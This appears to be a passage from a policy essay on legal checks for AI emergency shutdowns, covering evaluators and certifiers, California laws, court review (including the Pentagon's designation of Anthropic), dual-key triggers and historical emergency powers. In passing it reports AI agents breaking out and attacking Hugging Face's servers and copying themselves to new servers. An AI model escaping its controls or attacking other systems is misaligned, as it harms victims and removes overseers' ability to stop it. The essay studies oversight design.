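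The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also notes that Transluce can't publish its findings on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack. Apollo, however, may publicly explain the limits on its work, which at least helps readers judge how far to trust its conclusions.

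None of these evaluators certifies emergencies. They have no deadline for deciding whether a trigger has been met, and no official has to wait for their answer. But they already have laptops, clearance and some knowledge of the systems, so a legislature that wanted a body to certify emergencies quickly could build on their work.

### California's verifiers

California has begun to regulate the people who would do the certifying. Senate Bill 813, which became law in September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards choosing and regulating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, Random Lengths News reported. According to CalMatters, neither law requires developers to use these organisations.

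An early draft of Senate Bill 813 gave developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care if someone sued over harm the model caused, unless the evidence showed otherwise. Legislators later dropped this clause, which would have made certificates valuable to developers but also encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier.

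The state's November report would make independent assessment compulsory. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) indicates that the report also seeks audits that are accurate and not just for show. Licensed verifiers would test models throughout development and, as UA.News reported, give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials would still judge whether the evidence justified a shutdown, so the verifiers would provide evidence but would not certify that the trigger had been met. Lawmakers could also require a verifier's finding before a shutdown order or soon after it.

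### Objections and replies

Evaluators who need developers' cooperation may go easy on them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Commercial ties can make the pressure worse. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays for the work and with which it already ran a joint business group.

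CalMatters reported that California's panel suggests that state officials consider assigning evaluators to developers, and that the state revoke the licences of auditors who aren't independent enough. Assignment would remove much of the pressure to please developers, because an auditor who angered one company could still get work. But it would also give officials a new way to influence the result. An office that wanted to shut down a model could assign the most alarmist auditor available, so a different office, or a lottery among qualified auditors, should make the choice. Even then, an auditor could still hope for a job at the company later.

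Even an independent evaluator sees only what the developer shows it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from its evaluator, Apollo, because of security risks, technical infeasibility or the protection of intellectual property. These can all be honest reasons, but an evaluator can't easily tell when a developer is using them as excuses.

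Perez proposes that regulators and independent evaluators should have an enforceable right to the evidence a stop depends on. A developer could still hide a file that nobody else knows exists. The certifier can partly guard against this by collecting evidence from other sources, such as cloud providers' records of the computers an agent rents and victims' records of attacks. The law could also let a panel assume the worst about logs that a developer refuses to produce.

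There may not be enough qualified people to certify emergencies. One organization, METR, investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, has staff inside Anthropic and is assessing a training run at OpenAI. If the same few specialists certify every incident, they may repeat the same mistakes. Evaluation methods are also immature. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), thinks evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

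How much this matters depends on the trigger. Many network engineers could, without understanding how the model works, establish whether an agent has reached the open internet or broken into another company's servers. California's proposed trigger would require judging whether a model is about to cause a catastrophe, which far fewer people could do.

Speed is the hardest problem. The investigators arrived eight days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the intrusion, and their report took another four weeks. METR has since acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, although narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner, as The Decoder reported. An agent that is copying itself to new servers would keep spreading during that time. But the investigators were trying to explain why the agents behaved as they did, and a certifier wouldn't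 need to know that. OpenAI's own disclosure was enough to show that its agents had broken out and attacked another company.

A legislature could also let the minister issue an order that takes effect at once but lapses after three days unless the panel confirms it. Suppose the 10 units of harm from a false alarm come from a thirty-day shutdown. A mistaken order that ends after three days would do only about 1 unit of harm, so an impartial minister should give the order once the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/91, or about 1%, instead of 10%. Quick certification would therefore make shutdowns shorter but justify more of them. That would work well for an office assistant but poorly for a model that hospitals rely on, because much of the harm from shutting it down might happen in the first few hours.

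## Review by courts

A court usually gets involved in an AI emergency later than a certifier would, after a minister has given an order and somebody has sued. Judges are a strong check because they don't answer to the minister, but they work slowly and most know little about AI.

### Three arguments against an emergency order

Suppose AI agents appear to be breaking into the computers of water utilities, and a minister orders the developer of the underlying model to switch it off for everyone. The developer sues. It can argue that there was no emergency, because the utilities had hired a security firm to test their defences. It can argue that the law doesn't allow this kind of measure, for example because the statute lets the minister suspend accounts but not withdraw a whole model. It can argue that the shutdown was disproportionate, because blocking a single tool would have stopped the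 agents.

The developer needs to win only one of these arguments. Judges are most comfortable with the argument about what the law allows, since interpreting statutes is their job. Proportionality lets them accept the minister's account of the danger and still reject what she did about it. They are most reluctant to find that there was no emergency, because the minister usually knows more about the danger than they do, and people may die if the judges are wrong.

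How closely a court examines the minister's decision depends on the standard of review. If the court asks only whether she acted in good faith, it will uphold an order based on an honest mistake, such as taking a routine backup for an escaping model. It will strike down the same order if it decides for itself whether there was an emergency. A court may also take a middle course and require a reasonable factual basis, in which case it would probably strike down the order if she never asked the utilities what was happening. If the law allows no review, the order stands even if she knew that the break-ins were a test.

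### From no review to a fresh finding

The US Supreme Court came close to allowing no review in *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the case of a militiaman who refused to report for duty in the War of 1812. It held that the president alone decides whether an invasion, or the danger of one, justifies calling out the militia, and that his decision binds everyone else.

When President Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles in June 2025, a federal appeals court was slightly stricter. It asked whether his decision fell within a "range of honest judgment", which is roughly a test of good faith, and found that it probably did. Even a very deferential test can lead to a serious dispute about evidence. That October, a judge in Oregon applied the same test to Portland and found Trump's account of the protests there "untethered to the facts". An appeals panel soon disagreed with her, and a larger group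 of judges then set aside the panel's decision.

A single clause can also require several standards of review. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, even if that action departs from trade rules. The occasions it lists include a time of "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that the words "which it considers" leave the whole decision to the country invoking the clause.

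In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel disagreed. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Central Asia, and claimed that the panel had no power to review this. The panel rejected this claim. It held that "which it considers" applies to whether an action is necessary, but not to whether an emergency exists. It therefore decided for itself that there was an emergency, which was easy because relations between Russia and Ukraine had broken down in 2014. It let Russia define its own security interests in good faith, asked only whether the restrictions were a plausible way to protect them, and ruled in Russia's favor.

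In 2022, other WTO panels ruled against the United States, which had defended its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium as security measures. The panels found no emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had stopped hearing cases in 2019 because the United States was blocking new appointments. The appeals left the rulings without binding force.

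### Britain and Canada

After the attacks of September 2001, Britain's Parliament let the home secretary detain foreigners indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of international terrorism and couldn't deport them. This conflicted with the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. A state may depart from that right in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The detainees' court case is usually called the Belmarsh case, after the London prison where the government held several of them.

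In December 2004, eight of nine Law Lords, then Britain's highest judges, accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham reasoned that predicting what terrorists will do is largely a political judgement, to which courts should give great weight. The ninth, Lord Hoffmann, disagreed that there was an emergency because he thought terrorists could kill people without threatening the life of the nation.

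Seven of the eight judges nevertheless rejected the detentions. The law left British suspects free even if they posed the same threat, which suggested that detention wasn't strictly necessary. It also let a foreign suspect leave for any country that would take him, which made little sense if he was so dangerous. The June 2026 order barring foreigners from Fable had a similar weakness.

The judges could declare the statute incompatible with the Convention but could not strike it down, so the detention power remained until Parliament replaced it in March 2005. The European Court of Human Rights agreed with the judges in 2009 about both the emergency and the measure.

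Canadian judges went further and rejected the declaration of an emergency itself. In February 2022, lorry drivers protesting against pandemic rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act, banned some gatherings and had banks freeze protesters' accounts. It ended the emergency after nine days. The Act required the cabinet to believe "on reasonable grounds" that there was a threat to the security of Canada. The definition of such a threat came from the law on the country's intelligence service, and the relevant part requires serious violence for a political or similar purpose.

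In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court held that the cabinet had lacked reasonable grounds to declare an emergency. The intelligence service had found no threat that met its own definition. Police had used ordinary criminal law to seize a cache of weapons near one of the blocked crossings. Economic disruption, however costly, isn't serious violence. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in January 2026.

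The government lost in two courts, but the evidence was fairly close. Another judge, Paul Rouleau, led a public inquiry and concluded in 2023 that the cabinet had met the test, though he added that reasonable people could disagree. The outcome in court depended on the borrowed definition. If the Act had required only a danger to public order, as Article 48 of the Weimar constitution did, Mosley would have had little to compare the facts with.

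### Tariffs and troops in the United States

In early 2025, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs. The justices therefore didn't need to decide whether a trade deficit that had lasted for decades was an emergency. The ruling left the declarations in place, and Trump announced new tariffs under another statute the same day.

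The Court avoided a similar question about troops. In October 2025, Trump called up the National Guard to protect federal officers and buildings around Chicago, relying on a statute that applies when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". A district judge blocked the deployment, partly because she doubted the government's account of the protests.

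In *Trump v. Illinois*, on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to lift the block on deploying the National Guard in Illinois. It read "regular forces" as the full-time military, and found that the government hadn't identified a legal basis for using the military to enforce the law in Illinois. This reading made the seriousness of the protests irrelevant. The ruling was provisional, but Trump announced a week later that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

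| Case | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | The panel's own finding that an emergency existed | Russia won |
| Belmarsh (2004) | Proportionality and discrimination | Parliament replaced the detention power in 2005 |
| Canada's Emergencies Act (2024 and 2026) | No reasonable grounds for declaring an emergency | The government lost in two courts |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | The law doesn't allow this kind of measure | The tariffs fell, and others replaced them |
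| *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) | The law probably doesn't allow this kind of measure | The government withdrew the Guard |

Only one of the four governments that lost did so because judges rejected its claim of an emergency. These cases are famous rather than representative, but they suggest that an AI statute should give judges something more definite to review than the danger itself, such as a list of permitted measures or a duty to choose the least restrictive one.

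All these cases began because a government acted. If a minister ignores a real AI emergency, there is no order to challenge, and a court is unlikely to make her declare an emergency. Judicial review is therefore mostly a remedy for false alarms. It may make missed emergencies slightly more common, because an official who fears losing in court has another reason to wait.

### The Pentagon's finding against Anthropic

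In 2026, American courts reviewed a security finding about Anthropic, an AI company. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

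On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on 3 March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. One, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert sensitive military systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

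FASCSA also has a shortened procedure for urgent cases. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. This was a small self-judging trigger, because the official who wanted to skip the usual procedure also decided whether the case was urgent enough to justify it. The Pentagon then gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Replacing software in military systems takes time, but six months would also have been long enough to hear Anthropic's side first.

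The government based its whole case on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The memorandum was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the conclusion it was meant to support. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, the nearest thing the Pentagon had to an independent certifier, but it relied on Michael instead.

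Michael's main claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's staff answered in sworn statements that the company can't reach, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this. In a statement of 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates, and government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access wasn't the Pentagon's "true concern".

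### How two courts reached opposite results

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that an openly stated contract term isn't sabotage, and that Hegseth hadn't shown that he had considered any milder measure before asserting that none would work. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. The remaining fear, that Anthropic might sabotage a future version, applied to any software supplier. The government's only objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which it linked to the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that the measures were unconstitutional retaliation for speech.

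She also compared the finding with the government's behaviour. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. Officials who believe that a supplier is a saboteur don't usually seek more software from it, so a judge can weigh this kind of evidence without understanding how a model works.

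FASCSA challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. He reasoned that because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its terms through training, a defence system that relied on Claude might fail when soldiers needed it.

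This is a more plausible danger than secret sabotage, and a military buyer has good reason to care about it. But it may not be what Congress meant by a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that the majority's reading could cover a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills.

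The split arose partly because the cases involved different statutes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while the majority held that FASCSA "turns on what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Under that definition the government has little to prove, since every developer shapes its model's behaviour by training it. Similarly, if an AI emergency statute were loosely worded, ordinary events could satisfy its definition, and an official would rarely have to show that something alarming had happened.

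The courts also disagreed on points that the wording doesn't explain. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the majority found that it was responding to a failed negotiation. Lin saw no urgency, while the majority pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. The majority also thought that hearing Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's mind, so failing to do so did no harm. Lin refused to assume this. Her approach seems better, because the majority's reasoning gives officials less duty to hear the other side when they are more determined to act.

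The model's opacity also affected how far the judges deferred. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, apparently as a reason to accept the Pentagon's caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin observed that all such models are black boxes, so opacity couldn't show that Anthropic was especially dangerous. Nearly 150 former judges had urged the D.C. Circuit not to defer automatically whenever the government invokes national security, as Foretek reported in *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (2026).

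Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

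### Whether a court can act in time

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Lin's final ruling took 171 days, and the D.C. Circuit's took 200 even though that court had agreed to expedite the case. In Canada, the first ruling came almost two years after the emergency had ended. A ruling that late can still deter future abuse, but it can't restore access to a model while customers need it.

Courts can act faster through interim relief, a temporary order that protects one side until the final ruling. An American judge deciding whether to suspend a government measure considers how likely the challenger is to win, whether the challenger would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and whether the suspension would harm the government or the public.

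Lin granted interim relief 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit refused it in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 8 April, four weeks after Anthropic asked. The judges didn't predict who would win the case. They accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but regarded this as mainly financial and "relatively contained". They gave more weight to the danger of a court managing the military's AI suppliers during a war.

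Even 17 days is slow for an AI emergency. If Anthropic had sued over the Fable directive on 12 June, the day it arrived, and the judge had moved as fast as Lin did, the interim ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before the government actually restored access.

A judge may also be right to leave a doubtful order in place. In the invented figures used earlier, a needless shutdown does 10 units of harm and a missed emergency does 90. If a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the emergency is real, the company will probably win in the end, but suspending the shutdown is still too dangerous. The balance changes as the case goes on. If the 10 units come from thirty days of shutdown and the harm grows steadily, a needless shutdown would do about 67 units over the 200 days that the D.C. Circuit took. The judge should then suspend the order unless the chance of a real emergency is above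 about 43%.

Besides suspending an order or leaving it in force, a judge could let a model run with one capability disabled, or only for hospitals and other users who can't easily replace it. In the Fable dispute, the judge could have allowed everything except cybersecurity requests until engineers had tested the disputed trick.

### Who bears the burden in the meantime

Orders under both the AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposal would bind the developer while a court reviewed them, so the burden of any delay would fall on the developer and its customers. American importers likewise went on paying Trump's tariffs for almost nine months after a trade court first ruled against the tariffs in May 2025. Similarly, in *Prussia v. Reich*, the court refused an interim order, and the commissioner governed for three months before it ruled.

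A statute could instead make an order lapse after a few days unless a judge, rather than a certifying panel, confirmed it. The government would then have to file the case and produce its evidence, and delay would hurt the government rather than the company. Illness or a lost file could delay the court, so the statute should allow a brief extension while the judge reads the evidence.

The law can also give one side the burden of proof. When an American court reviews an agency's decision, the challenger must ordinarily show that the agency went wrong. On the free-speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that its criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken them anyway, and it failed to persuade Lin. For an AI shutdown, it would make sense for the burden to shift over time. On the first day, the minister might need only a reasonable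 factual basis. After a month, she has had time to gather evidence and should have to prove that the danger persists.

The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's losses as irreparable because the company could not recover them from the government even if it won. If a statute required the government to compensate developers for mistaken orders, officials would have a reason to be careful. But judges would have less reason to grant interim relief, since money could repair more of the harm. A hospital that lost its scheduling system would get nothing unless the statute covered users too.

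### Secret and technical evidence

Governments often say they can't reveal the evidence for an emergency. American judges sometimes read classified material without showing it to the other side. In an AI case, this would keep the evidence secret, but nobody who knows the AI company's systems could point out mistakes in it.

In Britain, a special advocate, who is a lawyer with security clearance, can represent a person's interests in a closed hearing. The advocate sees the secret evidence but generally can't discuss it with that person. A tribunal that used special advocates heard the Belmarsh detainees' cases. The Law Lords accepted that there was an emergency without seeing the secret material, because the government chose not to ask them to read it. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detainees must learn enough about the allegations to answer them, and found that some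 of the Belmarsh detainees hadn't learned enough.

A special advocate in an AI case would also need help from an engineer with security clearance. If the government claims that foreign agents have tampered with a model, a lawyer can ask how reliable the government's informant is, but she probably can't tell whether the alleged tampering would work. Secrecy may be less of an obstacle than governments claim. The Pentagon defended giving Anthropic no advance notice partly by citing its power under section 3252 to limit disclosure, but it then filed all its evidence on the public docket.

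Technical evidence is a more common problem. It was not an obstacle in the California case because Anthropic could explain its own systems and the government had no rebuttal. That would be less reassuring if the developer were hiding a real emergency, since a judge who hears only one competent witness will tend to believe that witness. The official's records may not help the judge either. In most reviews of agency decisions, an American court considers only the material that the agency had when it decided. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California admitted a statement from an Anthropic executive as background because the Pentagon's record contained nothing about how the technology worked. A statute could prevent such gaps in the record by requiring the minister to file the logs and expert advice behind an order when issuing it.

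Federal judges can also appoint their own experts, whom both sides may question. They rarely do so, and the process can be slow. In 1996 a judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to examine whether the implants caused disease. The scientists reported in 1998 that they had found no good evidence that the implants did. A court reviewing an AI shutdown would need an answer within days, so it would have to choose its experts and give them clearance before any emergency. Like certifiers, the experts should answer a narrow factual question, such as whether an agent reached a particular server.

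## Requiring a second decision-maker

A dual-key trigger can prevent a false alarm because the holder of the override power needs a second decision-maker's agreement before using it, just as a safe-deposit box opens only with both the bank's key and the customer's. A court can cut a false alarm short but usually can't prevent one, because the model is already off by the time the developer sues.

Many laws name a second body without giving it the power to block a decision. Suppose a minister wants to switch off a model and the statute also names a regulator. If she needs the regulator's consent, the regulator can stop her by refusing. If she only has to consult the regulator, she can go ahead over its objections, as the secretary of homeland security could under the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the confirmation rules already described, she acts at once and the order lapses unless a panel or a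 judge approves it within days. This avoids delay at the start, but if the alarm was false, the review can only shorten the shutdown.

### What a second judge does to the error rates

Suppose a judge of emergencies declares one in 10% of the cases where nothing is wrong and misses 10% of real emergencies. A second judge has the same error rates, and their mistakes are independent.

If two judges each err independently in 10% of cases, and the law requires both to agree before an emergency is declared, they raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases (10% of 10%). But they miss 19% of real emergencies, because both recognise only 81% (90% of 90%). If the law lets either judge declare an emergency alone, the figures swap, with 19% false alarms and 1% missed emergencies. Adding a second judge therefore reduces one error and increases the other, and which one falls depends on whether the law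 requires both to agree.

In the invented figures used earlier, a needless shutdown does 10 units of harm and a missed emergency does 90. If one in twenty of the cases that reach the judges is a real emergency, the average harm per case is 1.4 units with one judge, 0.95 if both must agree, and 1.85 if either may act. If three in ten are real, the averages are 3.4, 5.2 and 1.6, so requiring both to agree does the most harm.

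Here, a second decision-maker is worth having if fewer than 10% of cases are real. This threshold is again F/(F+M), the probability at which an impartial judge would declare an emergency. For a shutdown that does as much harm as the emergency, the threshold is 50%, so a second decision-maker is worth having unless most alarms are real. For a measure that does little harm, such as suspending one agent's passwords, a second decision-maker mostly causes delay.

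All this assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that both read the same dossier, and that it is misleading in 5% of cases of either kind, perhaps because an engineer labelled a routine backup as an escape. Each judge still errs 10% of the time overall, but half of those errors now come from the dossier, and both judges make them in the same cases.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed emergencies |
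|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% |
| Both must agree, unrelated mistakes | 1% | 19% |
| Either may declare, unrelated mistakes | 19% | 1% |
| Both must agree, half of mistakes from a shared dossier | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Both must agree, but the second copies the first | 10% | 10% |

With the shared dossier, even ten judges couldn't bring false alarms below 5%, though each would add to the missed emergencies.

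A shared superior causes a different kind of error, one that follows the superior's interests. A president can press two ministers to find an emergency when he wants one, or to find none when he has staked his reputation on the AI industry. The ministers' overall record might look good even though the check fails in the cases where he has a stake.

### The Roman dictator

The Roman Republic gave emergency powers to someone other than the person who declared the emergency. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) explains that the Senate could propose that the consuls, the two chief executives, appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself. Because he would be handing authority to someone else, he had good reason to resist unless the danger was serious. In the earlier model, his g is zero and his h is positive.

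The dictator had to leave office within six months, depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom broke the time limit. That record ends in 202 BC. Sulla and Caesar revived the title more than a century later and ignored the limit. The record also doesn't show how often a consul failed to name a dictator in a real emergency because he didn't want to give up command.

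Ackerman admires the system but thinks it would be odd for a modern country to replace its elected leader just when a crisis begins. An AI statute could borrow a smaller version, in which a minister declares the emergency but an agency outside her department directs the response. That would remove most of what she could gain from a false alarm. It might also make her slower to declare a real emergency, particularly if she would still be blamed for a mistake.

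### Germany's state of defence

Article 115a of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), added in 1968, defines a state of defence as an armed attack on the country or the imminent threat of one. The federal government must request a finding that this state exists, but it can't make the finding alone. The Bundestag, the lower house, must agree by two thirds of the votes cast, including at least a majority of all its members, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, must consent.

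If the situation demands immediate action and the Bundestag can't assemble in time or lacks a quorum, a joint committee of the two houses decides, again by a two-thirds majority. Ministers can't hold any of the Bundestag's seats on the committee. If an armed attack has begun and the responsible bodies can't make the finding at once, the constitution treats the finding as made when the attack started. The president announces that time as soon as circumstances allow.

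This automatic clause covers an actual attack but not a threatened one, which is sensible because an invasion is much harder to invent than a threat of invasion. In practice, the government would still have to act on the clause before anyone had confirmed that the attack happened and that parliament couldn't respond. The trigger is therefore self-judging for a while, but the government has to rely on two fairly visible facts.

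The Basic Law also forbids dissolving the Bundestag during a state of defence, so a chancellor and president couldn't repeat Hindenburg's 1930 dissolution of the Reichstag. Ackerman likes the rule for ending a state of defence less, because it continues until majorities in both houses vote to stop it. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how well these rules would work.

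An AI statute could let an order take effect without the second decision-maker's approval if nobody can reach that person. This would be most useful against a system that disrupts communications. But the minister must not be able to create the obstacle herself, as Serbia's government did with its ban on gatherings. The clause would also have to require a fact almost as plain as an invasion, such as AI agents breaking into another company's servers, and not just a suspicion that a model is hiding its abilities.

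### Two boards and a Treasury secretary

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American bank deposits up to $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally use the method that costs its insurance fund least, even if larger depositors lose money. The systemic risk exception lets it protect those depositors too. According to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must make a written recommendation to use the exception. The Treasury secretary must then determine that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that using the exception would prevent or reduce the harm.

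The secretary must also consult the president. Consultation is formally weaker than consent, but the president can dismiss the secretary, so a president's objection would probably be decisive.

Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023 and Signature Bank that Sunday. The FDIC's lawyers signed the memorandum recommending the exception at about 4:50 that Sunday afternoon. The FDIC's transcript, *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023), shows that the board came to order at 5:03, heard its staff, asked no questions, approved the recommendation by voice vote and finished at 5:17. Two of the five directors were at their first meeting, though the chairman noted that all of them had been able to review the cases beforehand. The Federal Reserve's board also voted unanimously, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen made her determinations the same day, about two days after Silicon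 Valley Bank closed.

Three decision-makers can evidently act quickly, but it is more doubtful that they judged separately. In the staff memorandum *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation*, Tetrick (2023) informed the directors that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary already expected to agree. The two agencies' staffs had gathered data together over the weekend, and FDIC lawyers had sent their materials to Treasury officials for comment. The acting comptroller of the currency, whose office is part of the Treasury, sat on the FDIC's board and made the motion. Powell (2023), writing to Yellen as the Federal Reserve's chair, used nearly the same words for each bank.

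Treasury staff did some checking of their own. They read public filings and spoke to asset managers and people from the venture capital industry, which was hardly neutral, since many of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were companies that venture capitalists had funded. Still, the three bodies mostly worked from a shared dossier.

They may all have been right. Other banks were losing deposits fast, and conditions had stabilised by the end of March. GAO thinks the rescue probably helped, but can't tell what would have happened without it. American Banker reported that Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, didn't consider either bank systemically important by itself but voted for the rescue because he feared runs on others. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) raises the possibility that those other banks could have coped without it, and that officials with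 broad powers have "itchy trigger fingers". The FDIC estimates the cost at $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from other banks.

The need for agreement didn't keep the power within its original purpose either. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials have invoked the exception six times, five of them in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. Congress had meant it for winding up failed banks, but none of those five cases involved a bank in FDIC receivership, and two supported programmes open to healthy banks. Everyone whose consent was required wanted a broader power. In 2010, Congress restricted the exception to banks in receivership. An AI statute that requires two decision-makers would likewise need to limit what the power allows, because the second may be as willing as the first to stretch it.

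### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman's own proposal, designed for terrorist attacks, has the legislature confirm the emergency afterwards. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two at most if it isn't. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority voted to continue it for two or three months. Another two months would require 60 percent, the next two 70 percent, and every extension after that 80 percent.

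An emergency declared on 1 March would need a simple majority by 8 March. If that vote extended it for two months, the government would need 60 percent in early May, 70 percent in early July and 80 percent from early September. At that point, 21 of the 100 US senators could end it.

Ackerman expects the rising threshold to change behaviour from the start, because a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has reason to use the powers carefully. Legislators who felt obliged to support the government just after an attack can later vote against an extension without looking weak. But the president also has more reason to hide mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to every document.

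Ackerman takes seriously the worry that officials with elaborate emergency powers will use them for moderate crises. Two other law professors, Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet, suggest that officials in a desperate situation might do better to break the law openly and face the consequences, unless the public chooses to forgive them. Ackerman replies that a panicking public might let the lawlessness grow. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrust the idea of setting the constitution aside to save it. In a second essay, *This Is Not a War* (2004), Ackerman defends his plan as a way of preventing permanent damage to fundamental rights.

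Another difficulty is that the thresholds rise with time whether or not the danger falls. Ackerman criticises Poland's constitution for ending an emergency after ninety days and one sixty-day extension, whatever the circumstances. His own scheme is more flexible, but a fifth of the legislature could still end the response to a real emergency. A large AI developer could probably find 21 sympathetic senators. But six months is long enough to pass an ordinary law, and perhaps a government that needs special powers for longer should have to persuade its opponents.

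The proposal is better suited to a long restriction on a whole class of models than to an order against one system. The order against Fable lasted 19 days, so if Congress had been in session, it would have voted on the order only once, and a bare majority could have extended it.

### Six hours in South Korea

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law but requires him to lift it if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it. *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024) describes how this rule worked on the night of 3 December 2024.

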